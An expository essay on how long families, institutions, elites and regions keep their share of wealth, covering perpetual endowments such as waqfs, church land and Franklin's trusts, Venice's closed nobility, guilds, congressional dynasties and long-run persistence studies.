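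Access to private companies matters more when companies grow large before they list. Trammell reports that private companies held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19 per cent by about the start of 2026. If an investor had owned 1 per cent of every listed company throughout, and nothing else, their share of all corporate capital would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.81 per cent, losing about half a per cent of its value each year. That calculation may overstate the harm, because private buyers who take over a listed company pay its shareholders, who can invest the money elsewhere.

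Trammell attributes the shift mainly to the growing importance of intangible assets, such as unpatented technology. Outsiders struggle to value them, and a company that explained them to the public would help its competitors. Large investors can pay for a private investigation, so they will offer more for the shares than the public would.

Small investors have some indirect access to private companies. They can buy shares in listed companies that own stakes in private ones, as Microsoft does in OpenAI. Banks also lend depositors' money to private firms, but the depositors receive interest and no share of the firms' growth.

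### What index funds changed

Cheap index funds have removed some of these obstacles and left others untouched.

| Obstacle to copying | Kind | Effect of cheap index funds |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the few winning shares in advance | Informational | Gone for listed companies |
| Judging a private company's technology | Informational | None |
| Spreading the cost of research and management | Scale | Mostly gone for listed companies, but not for private ones |
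| Rules that limit many private share sales to rich or professional investors | Legal | None, except through listed companies that own private ones |
| Buying a claim on a future founder's ideas | Legal, since nobody can sign away their future inventiveness | None |
| Surviving a market crash | Personal circumstances | The risk of any one company failing almost disappears, but the risk of a general crash remains |

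Small differences in annual fees compound into large differences in wealth. A fee of 1 per cent a year takes about 63 per cent of a fortune over a century, while a fee of 0.1 per cent takes about 10 per cent.

Nobody sold index funds to the general public before the 1970s, so the Vanderbilts and the Edwardian dukes had no easy way to follow the market. They could have bought dozens of different shares, and some did, but they had to choose the shares themselves or pay someone to do it. This difficulty, which rich families no longer face, may explain part of the share of wealth they lost. A rich family today also has the money and connections to invest in private companies, but it still cannot get the founder's own stake cheaply.

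## The accounts of churches, colleges, trusts and other perpetual institutions

Even a family that owns shares in every company will divide them among its heirs, spend some of the income and pay tax on the rest. A perpetual institution, such as a church, college or charitable trust, has no heirs and often pays little tax, so its wealth could compound for centuries. If an institution started with a millionth of a country's wealth and its share grew by 2 per cent a year, it would own all of that wealth after about 700 years. Several Oxford colleges are older than that, yet together they own only a tiny fraction of Britain's wealth.

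### Ways to hold property for ever

Mortmain ("dead hand") is the legal term for property that an institution holds permanently and can neither sell nor leave to an heir. Medieval kings disliked it because they collected dues when a landowner died or left a child as heir, and these dues never arose on land held by a monastery. England's Statute of Mortmain of 1279 banned new gifts of land to religious bodies, though the Crown later sold exemptions.

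The Islamic equivalent was the waqf, land or buildings that a founder permanently gave up to fund a service such as a mosque, a soup kitchen or an inn (Kuran 2001, *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law*). Rulers often confiscated private property but hesitated to touch a waqf, because its sacred status made seizure look impious. Founders could appoint themselves as managers on a good salary, and many waqfs mainly supported the founder's descendants. Kuran sees the system as a bargain in which property owners provided public services in return for security.

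In English law, a trustee holds property for someone else's benefit. From the seventeenth century, judges limited how long a family could control property this way. Under their rule against perpetuities, who will receive the property must be settled no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the trust began. Charitable trusts, however, can last for ever. South Dakota abolished the rule in 1983, Delaware largely did so in 1995, and many other American states have since dropped it or extended the limit to several centuries. Families there can now set up perpetual trusts too, but these are too new to show how they fare over centuries.

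### Church land and the states that took it

Estimates of the church's share of land in medieval western Europe mostly range from a fifth to a third. Some estimates put its share of Frankish land at a third by the ninth century, so the share did not keep compounding over the next seven hundred years. The figures in the table are rough, and historians dispute several of them.

| Owner | Estimated holdings | Seizure |
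|---|---|---|
| Buddhist monasteries in Tang China | More than 4,600 monasteries and 40,000 smaller temples | Emperor Wuzong closed nearly all of them in 845 and returned some 260,000 monks and nuns to taxable lay life |
| English monasteries | Up to a third of the land, though many estimates for the whole church are nearer a quarter | Henry VIII closed about 800 houses between 1536 and 1540 |
| French church | About a tenth of the land | The National Assembly nationalised it in November 1789 |
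| Spanish church | About a seventh of the land in Castile in the 1750s | Governments took and sold most of it from 1836 onwards |
| Mexican church | Between a fifth and a half of national wealth | An 1856 law forced it to sell land, and the government nationalised the rest in 1859 |

Most of these governments badly needed money, and the religious owners were rich, lightly taxed and unable to defend themselves. In England and Spain, lay landowners mostly kept their estates, and many bought church land cheaply. Perpetual institutions can therefore face a much higher risk of confiscation than other owners in the same country.

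Monasteries also had little scope to invest in anything better, because their land could not be sold before the dissolution (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2021, *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*). Strict settlements later tied the British aristocracy's wealth to land in much the same way.

### Waqfs

At the end of the eighteenth century, about 20,000 Ottoman waqfs had a combined income equal to a third of the state's revenue. Kuran infers from this that they controlled roughly a third of the empire's productive land. Waqfs owned half the farmland in Algeria in the mid-nineteenth century and a third of it in Tunisia in 1883. In the early 1920s they owned about an eighth of the cultivated land in Egypt and a seventh in Iran. Kuran accepts that some of these estimates depend on debatable assumptions, but says nobody disputes their order of magnitude.

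These large shares are weak evidence that waqfs compounded their wealth. Waqfs existed to spend their income on services or their founders' relatives, and much of the growth in their total share came from new founders. In Egypt, for example, people registered more than twice as many new waqfs in the eighteenth century as in the seventeenth. Land that entered the system seldom left it, so the total share could rise even if no single waqf grew.

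The law protected waqfs (Islamic endowments) for a long time. In the two and a half centuries before the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, at least six Mamluk rulers tried to confiscate major waqfs, and judges largely stopped them. In the 1470s the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II took hundreds of villages from waqfs to pay for his army and public works. The seizures caused such anger that his son gave the villages back.

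The protection failed in the nineteenth century. Soon after independence, Greece expropriated waqf land covering about a third of the country, and reforming governments across the Middle East later nationalised huge amounts of waqf property. Kuran thinks rigidity was partly to blame. Managers had to follow the founder's instructions exactly, and although they often evaded them, they had few lawful ways to adapt to a changing economy. As waqfs came to look useless, rulers found it easier to take their property. *Financing Kindness as a Society* places more of the blame on the new nation-states and their Westernisation programmes. Waqfs in Iran survived, and Jafar-Shaghaghi (2013) argues that they still hold vast property but no longer provide public services.

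### What Oxford and Cambridge colleges earned

Kuran cites the legal scholar Monica Gaudiosi's observation that the 1264 statutes of Merton College, Oxford, would have qualified as a waqf if they had been in Arabic. Merton still exists, so the legal form alone cannot explain why so many waqfs lost their property. Some colleges gained from confiscation. Henry VIII founded Trinity College, Cambridge, and Christ Church, Oxford, in 1546 with large property endowments, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Not as rosy*. Much of that property had belonged to monasteries.

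*The Rate of Return on Real Estate* (Chambers, Spaenjers and Steiner, 2021) uses the rent books and ledgers of Trinity, Christ Church, King's College and New College to calculate what their property earned between 1901 and 1983. The records contain more than 50,000 yearly observations of income from individual properties and nearly 1,800 purchases and sales. They cover repairs, unpaid rent and empty buildings, which most studies of property returns miss.

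After costs and inflation, farmland returned about 4.5 per cent a year and housing 2.3 per cent, with commercial property in between. Costs took 29 per cent of the rent from farms and 32 per cent from housing. Real rents on a given property hardly grew, and for housing they fell by about 1 per cent a year.

Jordà and colleagues, whose long-run series suggested that returns usually exceed growth, had estimated an annual return of 4.7 per cent on British housing over the same years. With all rent reinvested, £1 would have grown to about £43 at that rate but to only £6.50 at the colleges' rate. Chambers and colleagues think that earlier studies mistook improvements in the quality of new houses for gains to existing owners. British rent controls may also have held down returns in this period. The colleges owned other assets, so these figures do not measure the return on their whole endowments.

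The British economy roughly quadrupled between 1901 and 1983, growing by about 1.7 per cent a year. A college could have spent about 2.8 per cent of the value of its farmland each year and still kept pace with the economy, but only 0.6 per cent of the value of its housing, or a fifth of the net rent. If it had spent all the rent from its housing, the houses would have lost more than two fifths of their real value and about 86 per cent of their value relative to the economy, even without any government confiscation.

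American universities have recently earned far more from shares, private companies and other assets. According to TIFF's *FY26 Endowment Performance Drivers* (2026), endowments above $1 billion that have published results earned an average of 19.3 per cent in the 2026 financial year. A mix of 70 per cent global shares and 30 per cent bonds earned 17.6 per cent, so most of the gain came from a strong market. Harvard, founded in 1636, has the largest university endowment. Even with nearly four centuries of new gifts, it was worth about $57 billion in 2025, or roughly 0.03 per cent of American household wealth.

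### Benjamin Franklin's 200-year bequests

Unlike most institutions, Benjamin Franklin's bequests began with a stated growth target. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money to young tradesmen at 5 per cent interest. They could spend none of it for 100 years (Billy Penn, 2023). Most of it would then go to public works, and the rest would grow for another century.

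According to *Ben Franklin Trusts* (Carosa 2017), Franklin forecast that £1,000 would grow to about £131,000 in a century, as it would at 5 per cent a year. He wanted each city to spend £100,000 of this and reinvest the other £31,000, which would become about £4 million by 1990.

Franklin's Boston trust ended with $4.5 to $5 million and his Philadelphia trust with $2 to $2.3 million. *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) compares a combined $6.5 million in 1991 with a forecast of $36 million. *The Tale of Two Trusts* (Carosa, 2017) reports smaller shortfalls, of nearly 33 per cent in Boston and almost 70 per cent in Philadelphia. The exchange rate probably explains the difference, since the forecast of £4 million for each city was worth about $18 million at the rate of Franklin's day but only about $7 million at the 1990 rate.

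The bequests lost share by either measure. Together they were worth about $9,000 in 1790, when American output was about $190 million a year. By 1990 output was about $6 trillion, and the funds' value relative to it had fallen by more than 97 per cent. Most of the money had left the funds at the halfway point, as planned. Even if all of it had stayed and grown at the same rate, the funds would have lost about nine tenths of their share.

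Franklin's plan would have shrunk relative to the American economy even if everything had gone well. At 5 per cent, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, while American output, measured in dollars, grew about 32,000-fold. He chose a safe, useful investment that grew more slowly than the country, whose territory and population were expanding rapidly.

The loans also went out of date as factories replaced apprenticeships. Boston used its first payout to help create a technical school, which opened in 1908, and more than 7,000 medical students received loans from its fund between 1960 and 1990, according to Mental Floss' *200-Year-Old Gift From Benjamin Franklin to Boston and Philadelphia*. Philadelphia's money helped build a science museum. Carosa blames much of the shortfall on interference by politicians. Boston's fund was worth five times as much as Philadelphia's in the early 1950s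 but only about twice as much at the end.

### Spending rules and costs

Modern American foundations can invest more widely than Franklin's trustees could, but since 1969 the law has required them to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year. Fortune's *Philanthropy's best kept secret* (2026) reports that the rule is unchanged and that many foundations pay out only the required 5 per cent.

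To pay out 5 per cent of its assets a year and keep its share of an economy growing at 2 per cent, a foundation must earn about 7 per cent a year after inflation and costs. If it earns 5 per cent, its real wealth stays constant, but its share halves in 35 years. Binfarè and Zimmerschied (2023), in *Investing with Purpose*, found that large foundations earned about one percentage point a year more than the risks they took would explain. They also calculated that a cautious portfolio loses real wealth over time under the 5 per cent payout rule.

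Foundations as a group have still grown. *Pay It Forward?* (Galle 2016) puts the investments of American foundations and similar bodies at about $1 trillion and rising. But new donations add to that total, as new founders added to the waqfs' land.

Managers can also drain a fund once its founder is no longer watching. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* reports that a foundation's ratio of administrative costs to grants rises by about 12 per cent when its last living donor dies. The direct effect is small. If overheads rise from 10 to 11.2 cents per dollar of grants, a foundation that gives away 5 per cent of its assets each year loses an extra 0.06 per cent.

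### The odds of lasting for centuries

The best-known estimates of how often long-lived institutions fail come from research on patient philanthropy, the idea that donors may do more good by investing for decades or centuries before giving. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) analyses how such donors should divide their money between present and future projects. In a podcast interview (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), Trammell gave a "very tentative" estimate that institutions designed to last lose their money or abandon their values at a rate of half a per cent a year.

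At that rate, an institution has a 50 per cent chance of surviving for about 139 years, an 8 per cent chance of surviving for 500 years, and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving for 1,000. These odds alone cannot explain why no institution owns everything. If survivors' shares grew by 1 per cent a year, they would be about 145 times as large after 500 years. The average share, counting the 92 per cent of institutions that failed as zero, would still be about 12 times as large. For the average to stay flat, spending, poor returns and costs must have offset most of the potential growth, and confiscation the rest.

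Trammell's estimate includes institutions that kept their money but changed their purpose. Some medieval religious orders took vows of poverty seriously at first but had palaces 200 years later. Readers commenting on a Founders Pledge (2020) proposal for a fund that might last for centuries pointed to the Ford Foundation, whose money came from the conservative Henry Ford and later supported liberal causes. The foundation still has flexible influence, but Ford's values no longer guide it. Strict rules can prevent this kind of drift, but they can also make an institution obsolete, as the waqfs show.

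Michael Dickens's *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* adopts Trammell's figure and calculates a much lower rate for nationwide confiscation. Of 23 major countries, only Russia and China expropriated investors generally between 1900 and 2018, a rate of 0.05 per cent a year when countries are weighted by the size of their stock markets. This rate is probably too low for perpetual institutions because it leaves out seizures aimed at one kind of owner, such as those in England, Spain and Mexico.

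The choice of loss rate hardly matters over short periods. Hoeijmakers (2020), in *Investing to Give*, found that the risk of losing the money or its purpose was the least important of three factors over ten years. A loss rate of half a per cent a year would add up to only about 5 per cent over the decade. Founders Pledge has since launched a Patient Philanthropy Fund, and reported in *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season* that it held about $2 million.

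A large fund might attract attempts to take its money, and Robert Wiblin suggested in the interview that it could split itself up as it grew. Trammell replied that a larger fund could also pay for better legal protection. The waqfs suggest that being small is not enough, since the Ottoman Empire had some 20,000 of them and their size did not protect them as a group. Spreading property across countries seems more promising, because the Catholic Church lost its land in one country after another but never in all of them at once.

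A single government can close thousands of institutions at once, so their failures are not independent. The 800 English monasteries provide little more evidence about the yearly risk of confiscation than one monastery would. The effective sample size is the number of separate governments and periods, which is small, so the true rate could be well above or below half a per cent.

Survivorship bias makes estimated loss rates too low, because historians know more about Merton College than about a school that closed in 1350. Suppose a hundred institutions began 500 years ago and ten survive, a loss rate of 0.46 per cent a year. If records remain of all ten survivors but only twenty of the ninety failures, a third seem to have survived, and the rate appears to be 0.22 per cent.

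The same correction applies to their wealth. At Trammell's rate, about twelve institutions must have started for every one that still has its money and purpose intact after 500 years. If all twelve began with equal shares and the survivor tripled its own, the group's combined share has still fallen by three quarters.

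## Histories of elites that kept their position by restricting entry

Monasteries and waqfs could not stop a government that wanted their property, but an elite that controls the government can forbid other people to compete with it. Sociologists call this closure. Max Weber described how a group uses some trait of its rivals, such as their religion, birth or schooling, as a reason to bar them from an opportunity. Frank Parkin, in *Marxism and Class Theory* (1979), distinguished exclusion, by which a group keeps out the people below it, from usurpation, by which those people push their way in. Raymond Murphy, in *Social Closure* (1988), stressed that the strongest barriers are those the state enforces by law.

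An elite's success behind a barrier to entry is weak evidence of how it would do in open competition. The years just before the barrier went up are more informative, and Venice has records from both before and after.

### Newcomers in Venice before 1297

Medieval Venice grew rich by carrying goods between western Europe and the eastern Mediterranean. A spring voyage to Constantinople could double the money invested in it by July, but few people could afford a cargo. In *International Trade and Institutional Change*, Puga and Trefler describe the colleganza, a contract that let poorer merchants take part. An investor supplied the capital and stayed at home, while a merchant traded the goods abroad. The investor usually received three quarters of any profit and bore any loss.

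Zaccaria Stagnario, the grandson of a slave, took 300 pounds of Venetian pennies to Constantinople for an investor in 1199. If he doubled the money, he would keep 75 pounds without risking any capital of his own. By 1207 he was rich enough to finance other men's voyages.

Successful merchants also won seats in the Great Council, the city's parliament. Puga and Trefler sorted 8,178 names from its membership lists for 1261–96 into families. In the early 1260s, 162 families held all the seats, and 21 of them held half. Thirty years later, 47 of the 162 had no seats, and 50 new families, most of them in long-distance trade, held 13 per cent. The Falier family, which had produced two doges (heads of state), fell from sixth place to seventeenth.

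The original families therefore lost about half a per cent of their share of seats each year, a rate that would have halved it in some 140 years. This somewhat exaggerates their decline, because they started with every seat and so could only lose as a group, and because small families often dropped out of the Council and later returned. These effects less easily explain the losses of great families such as the Falier, which lost political ground even though they could invest in the same voyages as the newcomers.

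### How the Venetian elite closed

In February 1297, after four similar motions had failed, Venice's Great Council changed its rules. Anyone who had sat in the previous four years would return if 12 members of a smaller body, the Council of Forty, approved. Outsiders faced much greater obstacles. By 1323 a man could sit only if his father and grandfather had done so.

Armed opponents tried to force their way into the chamber of Venice's Great Council in 1300, and a larger revolt nearly succeeded in 1310. The ruling families responded by creating the Council of Ten, which ran a secret police. They also admitted people to the Great Council who might otherwise have joined the next revolt. Of the 257 families in the Great Council in 1323, 107 had held no seats just before the closing. Membership grew from about 415 to about 950, so each member's vote counted for less than half as much as before.

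Puga and Trefler explain this with a model in which a group can shut others out only if it would win the resulting fight. If one member can match four outsiders in battle, the group must make up at least a fifth of the population. Barring people from trade angers more of them than barring them from politics does, so the ruling group has to recruit more members before it can bar outsiders from trade too.

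The state then limited trade in the 1320s. It took over the galleys that carried spices, silk and bullion, and auctioned each voyage only to nobles. A law of 1324 also forbade merchants to ship goods worth more than their assessed wealth, which would have stopped Stagnario at the start of his career.

Commoners took part in 51 per cent of the surviving colleganza contracts from 1241–61 and 27 per cent of those from 1310–23, but only one of the 34 from 1324–42. All 34 come from a single notary, whose choice of clients might explain the difference, but commoners also became rarer in his own contracts, having taken part in 7 of his 44 from before 1324.

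### Which Venetian families gained

Before the closing, 1.2 per cent of families left the Council each year, and afterwards the rate fell to 0.14 per cent. At that rate, half of the families would still have had seats after nearly 500 years. Most of the fall was automatic, because membership had become hereditary. A hereditary seat did not guarantee wealth, and many nobles became poor after the plague of 1348. Because they could vote, they obtained a system of government jobs that amounted to welfare.

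A much smaller group took over the galley trade. Between 1495 and 1529, 12 families held half of all galley shares. A cargo could be worth more than 150,000 ducats, and rich families pooled their capital through marriage to control whole convoys. Puga and Trefler used 6,959 noble marriages to measure how well connected each family was, and all 12 were in the best-connected tenth in the fifteenth century. Every family in that tenth had been in the top quarter of the Council, by number of seats, before 1297, so none of them had been admitted during the closing.

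Early power did not guarantee later success. The Tron and Venier families held many seats before 1297 but married less well, and others increasingly shut them out of the galleys. These figures also don't measure wealth directly. Puga and Trefler could not track inequality over time because the only systematic register of Venetian wealth dates from 1379, but they found that a family's rank in the register closely matched its rank in the marriage network.

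The leading families probably kept or increased their share of the galley trade until at least 1530, but the trade was losing importance. By the mid-1500s industry had overtaken shipping as the main driver of the Venetian economy. Venetian laws could not stop merchants elsewhere from competing, and in the seventeenth century Venice declined from the leading port of the Mediterranean to a fairly minor one. A family that kept 2 per cent of the city's wealth throughout would still have lost half its share of Europe's wealth if the city's share had halved.

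The nobility also shrank. A noble line ended when its last man died without a legitimate son, and closed entry kept new families from replacing it. Davis (1962), in *The Decline of the Venetian Nobility as a Ruling Class*, describes nobles becoming poorer and fewer until the government ran short of men. Wars against the Ottomans had also emptied the treasury, according to History Walks Venice's *The Venetian Nobility*. In the seventeenth century the nobles admitted 125 new families, officially as a reward for services, after agonising over sharing their status, according to Raines (1991) in *Power or exclusive noble rights*. The nobles had to admit outsiders to keep the group going, and it ruled until the French army arrived in 1797.

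### Guilds and the families inside them

Craft guilds restricted entry on a much larger scale. From about 1100, most craftsmen in European towns could work for themselves only if they belonged to the guild for their trade. Ogilvie's *The Economics of Guilds* (2014) argues that guilds shared their monopoly profits with rulers, who punished unlicensed competitors in return.

Ogilvie's *Thinking Carefully About Inclusiveness* (2020) found that the fee to become a guild master averaged 276 days of a labourer's wages. Masters' sons paid 43 per cent of what other local applicants paid. Across 499 guilds, 37 per cent of members were sons of members.

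In *Access to the Trade* (2020), Prak, Crowston and colleagues studied more than 100,000 masters in 27 towns and concluded that most guilds were fairly open. Masters' children made up about a quarter of new masters in France and the Low Countries, usually less than a fifth in England, and 44 per cent in Germany. Most guilds also recruited more than half of their new masters from outside the town. Prak and colleagues add that family ties are strong even without guilds. In industrial Lancashire, more than 60 per cent of textile workers had followed their fathers into the trade.

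These findings are easier to reconcile than the two sides suggest. If forty people want to enter a trade each year and the guild admits ten, it can keep prices high even if eight of the ten are outsiders. The proportion of outsiders among new masters shows who benefited from the monopoly but gives little indication of how much.

The families within a guild could change quickly. If 37 per cent of masters in each generation are masters' sons, only about 5 per cent of masters three generations later descend from the original group through an unbroken line of masters. In the small German town of Wildberg, where more than 90 per cent of weavers followed their fathers into the trade, the figure would be at least 73 per cent. Most guilds were closer to the first case, so they kept their privileged position while the families holding it changed.

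Epstein (1998) argued that guilds lasted because they trained apprentices and spread new techniques, and disappeared only because governments abolished them. The claim about abolition fits France, which abolished its guilds in 1791, and the countries that French armies occupied, but it fits England poorly. According to Ogilvie, only a quarter of the English guilds that existed in 1500 survived to 1600, as industry moved to the countryside and later to towns such as Manchester and Birmingham, where guilds were absent or powerless. Guild members lost their position to competition once outsiders could work beyond the guild's reach.

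### Whether landed England was open

Lawrence and Jeanne Stone traced the owners of large country houses in Hertfordshire, Northamptonshire and Northumberland for *An Open Elite? England 1540–1880* (1984), and found that few businessmen had bought their way into the landed elite. Historians had long believed that England's landowners survived by absorbing successful merchants. Families without sons often left their estates to a nephew or a daughter's husband, who took the family name, and some old names survived only in this way.

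Other historians, including Eileen and David Spring, thought the Stones' figures showed a more open elite than the book concluded. The result depends heavily on whether one counts owners or families. If a new family buys each house every hundred years and each owner holds it for 25, only a quarter of owners are buyers. The elite then looks closed, although no family keeps a house for more than a century. The Stones' sample also leaves out merchants who bought smaller estates.

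Venice reserved its galleys for a hereditary caste, but no law did the same for English land. If merchants seldom bought great estates, it may be because owners seldom sold them or because merchants could earn more elsewhere. If merchants could earn more elsewhere, landowners could keep their houses for centuries while their share of national wealth fell.

### Rulers who blocked railways and factories

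Some elites have tried to keep out a technology as well as the people who would profit from it. For example, guilds that had forbidden the multi-shuttle ribbon loom persuaded most European governments to block imports of the cheap ribbons woven on it. Rulers may also fear that economic change will reduce their power, even if it makes the country richer.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) argue in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* that rulers are most likely to block change when they have few rivals but could still lose power. To see why in a simplified case, suppose a ruler takes a fixed share of national output and a new technology would raise output by half.

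- A secure ruler's risk of losing power rises from 0 to 5 per cent. The ruler's expected income rises from 1 to about 1.43 (1.5 × 0.95), so the ruler accepts the technology.
- A ruler with strong rivals sees the risk rise from 50 to 55 per cent. Expected income rises from 0.5 to about 0.68, so this ruler accepts it too.
- A ruler with few rivals sees the risk jump from 10 to 50 per cent. Expected income falls from 0.9 to 0.75, so the ruler blocks it.

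Acemoglu and Robinson use this theory to explain why Britain, Germany and the United States industrialised in the nineteenth century while the landed aristocracies of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted. Shchukin cites the emperors Nicholas I of Russia and Francis I of Austria, who held back railway building in the landowners' interests. Nicholas did allow a line between St Petersburg and Moscow, which opened in 1851. Both empires were also poorer than Britain and might have built fewer railways under any ruler.

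Acemoglu and Robinson add that foreign threats make blocking less attractive to elites, because a country that falls behind may lose a war. An elite that can control competition at home may still lose influence abroad, as happened in Venice.

### Political families in the US Congress

Seats in the US Congress cannot legally be inherited, but the Breckinridge family placed 17 members there between 1789 and 1978. In *Political Dynasties*, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Snyder (2009) found that nearly 9 per cent of all members up to 1996 had a relative who had entered before them. In the 1990s, about 3.5 per cent of new members had a father who had served in Congress, at least 354 times the rate expected if fathers' occupations made no difference. The equivalent figure for doctors was 24 times.

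Talent or ambition might run in these families, so Dal Bó and colleagues tested whether holding office itself helps relatives enter Congress. They compared members of the House of Representatives who narrowly won their first re-election with those who narrowly lost. Luck largely decides close contests, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Of those who won by less than 2.5 per cent of the vote, 8.2 per cent later had a relative enter Congress, compared with 3.6 per cent of those who lost by less than 2.5 per cent.

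These percentages represent only about 22 winners and 9 losers, but wider vote margins gave similar results, as did a separate test based on how well other members of the same party did in the same state and year. Overall, serving more than one term roughly doubled the chance that a relative would follow. Rossi found the same kind of effect in Argentina, where the 1983 Congress randomly assigned members terms of different lengths.

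Lucky politicians could therefore pass on some of their advantage, unlike the winners of Georgia's land lottery, whose sons were no richer than the losers' sons. Dal Bó and colleagues suspect that politicians' relatives inherited a well-known name and local contacts, because these relatives were more likely than other members to represent the state where they were born and less likely to have held public office before. A name that voters already know is harder for a rival family to copy than a campaign strategy.

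Even so, more than nine in ten members had no relative follow them into Congress. The proportion with an earlier relative in Congress fell from 11 per cent before 1859 to 7 per cent after 1966. Dynasties were more common in states where one party dominated, though this pattern weakens when larger groups of new members are given more weight. A family can therefore have an advantage in competing for seats and still quickly lose its original share of them.

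### How closed and open elites ended

| Elite | Rules for newcomers | What ended or weakened it | What happened to the original families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venetian nobility, 1297–1797 | Hereditary, with a few large admissions | Poverty, too few heirs and finally French invasion | A few dominated the best trade for two centuries, while many became poor |
| Craft guilds, about 1100–1883 | Open to some men for a fee, with discounts for sons | Competition in England, abolition in much of Europe | Other families replaced most of them within a few generations |
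| English landed elite, 1540–1880 | Open in law, but few estates for sale | Mainly cheap food imports, taxes and a wider vote, from the 1870s | Many survived through nephews and daughters' husbands |
| Families in Congress, from 1789 | Open by election | Other candidates | Most had only one member |

Elites that restricted entry did not clearly last longer than those that stayed open. The Venetian nobility ruled for five centuries after it closed to new families, but England's great landowners kept their position for more than three centuries even though people didn't need to inherit the right to buy land. Most guilds outlasted their founding families because they kept admitting outsiders.

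The comparison is also biased because elites do not restrict entry at random. Venice's leading families did so when newcomers were already taking their seats, while a secure elite has less reason to risk a revolt by shutting people out. If elites tend to restrict entry when they are already in trouble, doing so may prolong their power considerably even if closed elites last no longer than open ones.

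## Statistical studies of regional and national prosperity over centuries

Venice's leading families lost ground along with their city. Economists use persistence studies to find out how long whole cities, regions and countries keep their position. A persistence study records some feature of many places in the distant past, such as the proportion of people who lived in towns, and tests whether it predicts how prosperous those places are today. The usual equation is

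logarithm of income per person today = *a* + *b* × historical measure + other influences

If *b* is positive, places that were once ahead tend to be ahead now, and if it is negative, the order has tended to reverse. Researchers also report how much of the variation in present incomes the historical measure accounts for.

The equation cannot show why a link exists. An early lead may have caused the later one, or a lasting condition, such as climate or access to the sea, may have caused both. The link may also be a coincidence, which is harder to rule out than most of these studies assumed.

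### Technology in 1000 BC and AD 1500

Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010), in *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?*, scored the territories of today's countries by the technologies people used there before European colonisation. For 1500 they looked for steel, paper, the magnetic compass, field artillery and about twenty others. For 1000 BC and about AD 1 they used simpler measures, such as whether people had writing, wheeled vehicles or iron tools. The scores run from 0 to 1 and give equal weight to farming, transport, communications, industry and war.

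Across 111 countries, a score of 1 rather than 0 in 1500 is associated with about five times the income per person in 2002. But the 1500 scores account for only 18 per cent of the variation in incomes, and the scores for 1000 BC for only 3 per cent. The older scores predict the 1500 scores well. Early leads therefore tended to last from one period to the next, but enough changed each time that a lead in 1000 BC is a weak predictor of incomes today.

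The leading civilisations also changed places.

| Civilisation | 1000 BC | About AD 1 | AD 1500 | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| China | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| India, Pakistan and Bangladesh | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

The last column is not comparable with the others, because it measures how intensively people use modern technologies, with the United States at 1. The two earliest columns are rough, because the archaeological atlas behind them automatically gave the top score to societies with written histories. Even so, Western Europe moved from last to first among the four civilisations by 1500, and China later fell far behind it. These changes barely affect the worldwide correlation, which mostly reflects the much larger gap in 1500 between the four and the rest of the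 world.

### The reversal of fortune

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2002), in *Reversal of Fortune*, found that among 41 former European colonies, those that were richer in 1500 tended to be poorer in 1995. They had no direct income figures for 1500, so they used the percentage of people living in towns of 5,000 or more. A territory where this figure was ten percentage points lower in 1500 was about twice as rich in 1995.

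About 9 per cent of people in what is now Guatemala lived in towns in 1500, and nobody did in what is now Uruguay. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that Guatemala was then about 42 per cent richer per person, but Uruguay is now about twice as rich as Guatemala. Regression to the mean would have narrowed the original gap but not reversed it.

Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the conditions Europeans found when they arrived. In populous, prosperous places such as Mexico and Peru, Europeans could profit by forcing people to work in mines or by taking over existing systems of tribute, which concentrated power in a small elite. Where few people lived, Europeans settled in large numbers and set up laws that protected their own property. The reversal came mainly in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when industrial technology benefited countries where many people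 could safely invest. If this is right, a colonial elite could keep its share of a country's wealth while the country fell behind.

The evidence for a general reversal is weak. Without the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the estimated effect shrinks by two fifths and is no longer statistically significant. *The Reversal of Fortune Thesis Reconsidered* (2010) used a different measure of urbanisation that covered more places and found a positive correlation between early and modern prosperity, but it was small enough to be due to chance.

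### Places and peoples

Those four settler countries are also the main exceptions in Comin and colleagues' data. Their territories were among the least technologically advanced in 1500 and are now among the richest. But most of their inhabitants today descend from people who lived elsewhere in 1500.

In *Post-1500 Population Flows and The Long-Run Determinants of Economic Growth and Inequality*, Putterman and Weil (2010) estimated where the ancestors of each country's present population lived in 1500. Researchers can use these estimates to replace a measure of a territory's history with the average for its people's ancestors. If a territory scored 0.1 for technology in 1500, and four fifths of its people now descend from immigrants whose homelands scored 0.9, its ancestral score is 0.74 (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1).

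This adjustment strengthens the link with modern income. Ancestral scores for 1500 account for 50 per cent of the variation in incomes, compared with 18 per cent for the territories' own scores. An ancestral score of 1 rather than 0 is associated with 26 times the income, compared with five times for the territories' own scores. When Comin and colleagues put both scores into one equation, the territory's own score no longer predicted income.

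In *Persistence of Fortune*, Chanda, Cook and Putterman (2014) made the same adjustment to Acemoglu and colleagues' data. They confirmed the reversal for territories but found persistence for peoples and their descendants. Australia fits both findings. The territory went from one of the least technologically advanced to one of the richest, while the descendants of British emigrants stayed near the top and Aboriginal Australians lost most of their land.

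Geography may explain part of the link with ancestry, since European settlers preferred temperate places. When Comin and colleagues controlled for being landlocked and for either latitude or a tropical climate, the 26-fold difference shrank to between 6-fold and 13-fold. Chanda and colleagues' results shrank similarly sharply, according to EconLog (2016), an economics blog.

Economists also disagree about what the ancestors passed on. Enrico Spolaore and Romain Wacziarg, in their 2013 survey *How Deep Are the Roots of Economic Development?*, concluded that traits passed down over many generations affect development. These traits could be cultural or biological, and could raise productivity directly or make it easier to adopt other societies' inventions. But settlers also brought money, trading connections and laws that favoured them over the existing inhabitants. They built better institutions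 mainly for themselves, so the ancestry results also fit Acemoglu and colleagues' explanation.

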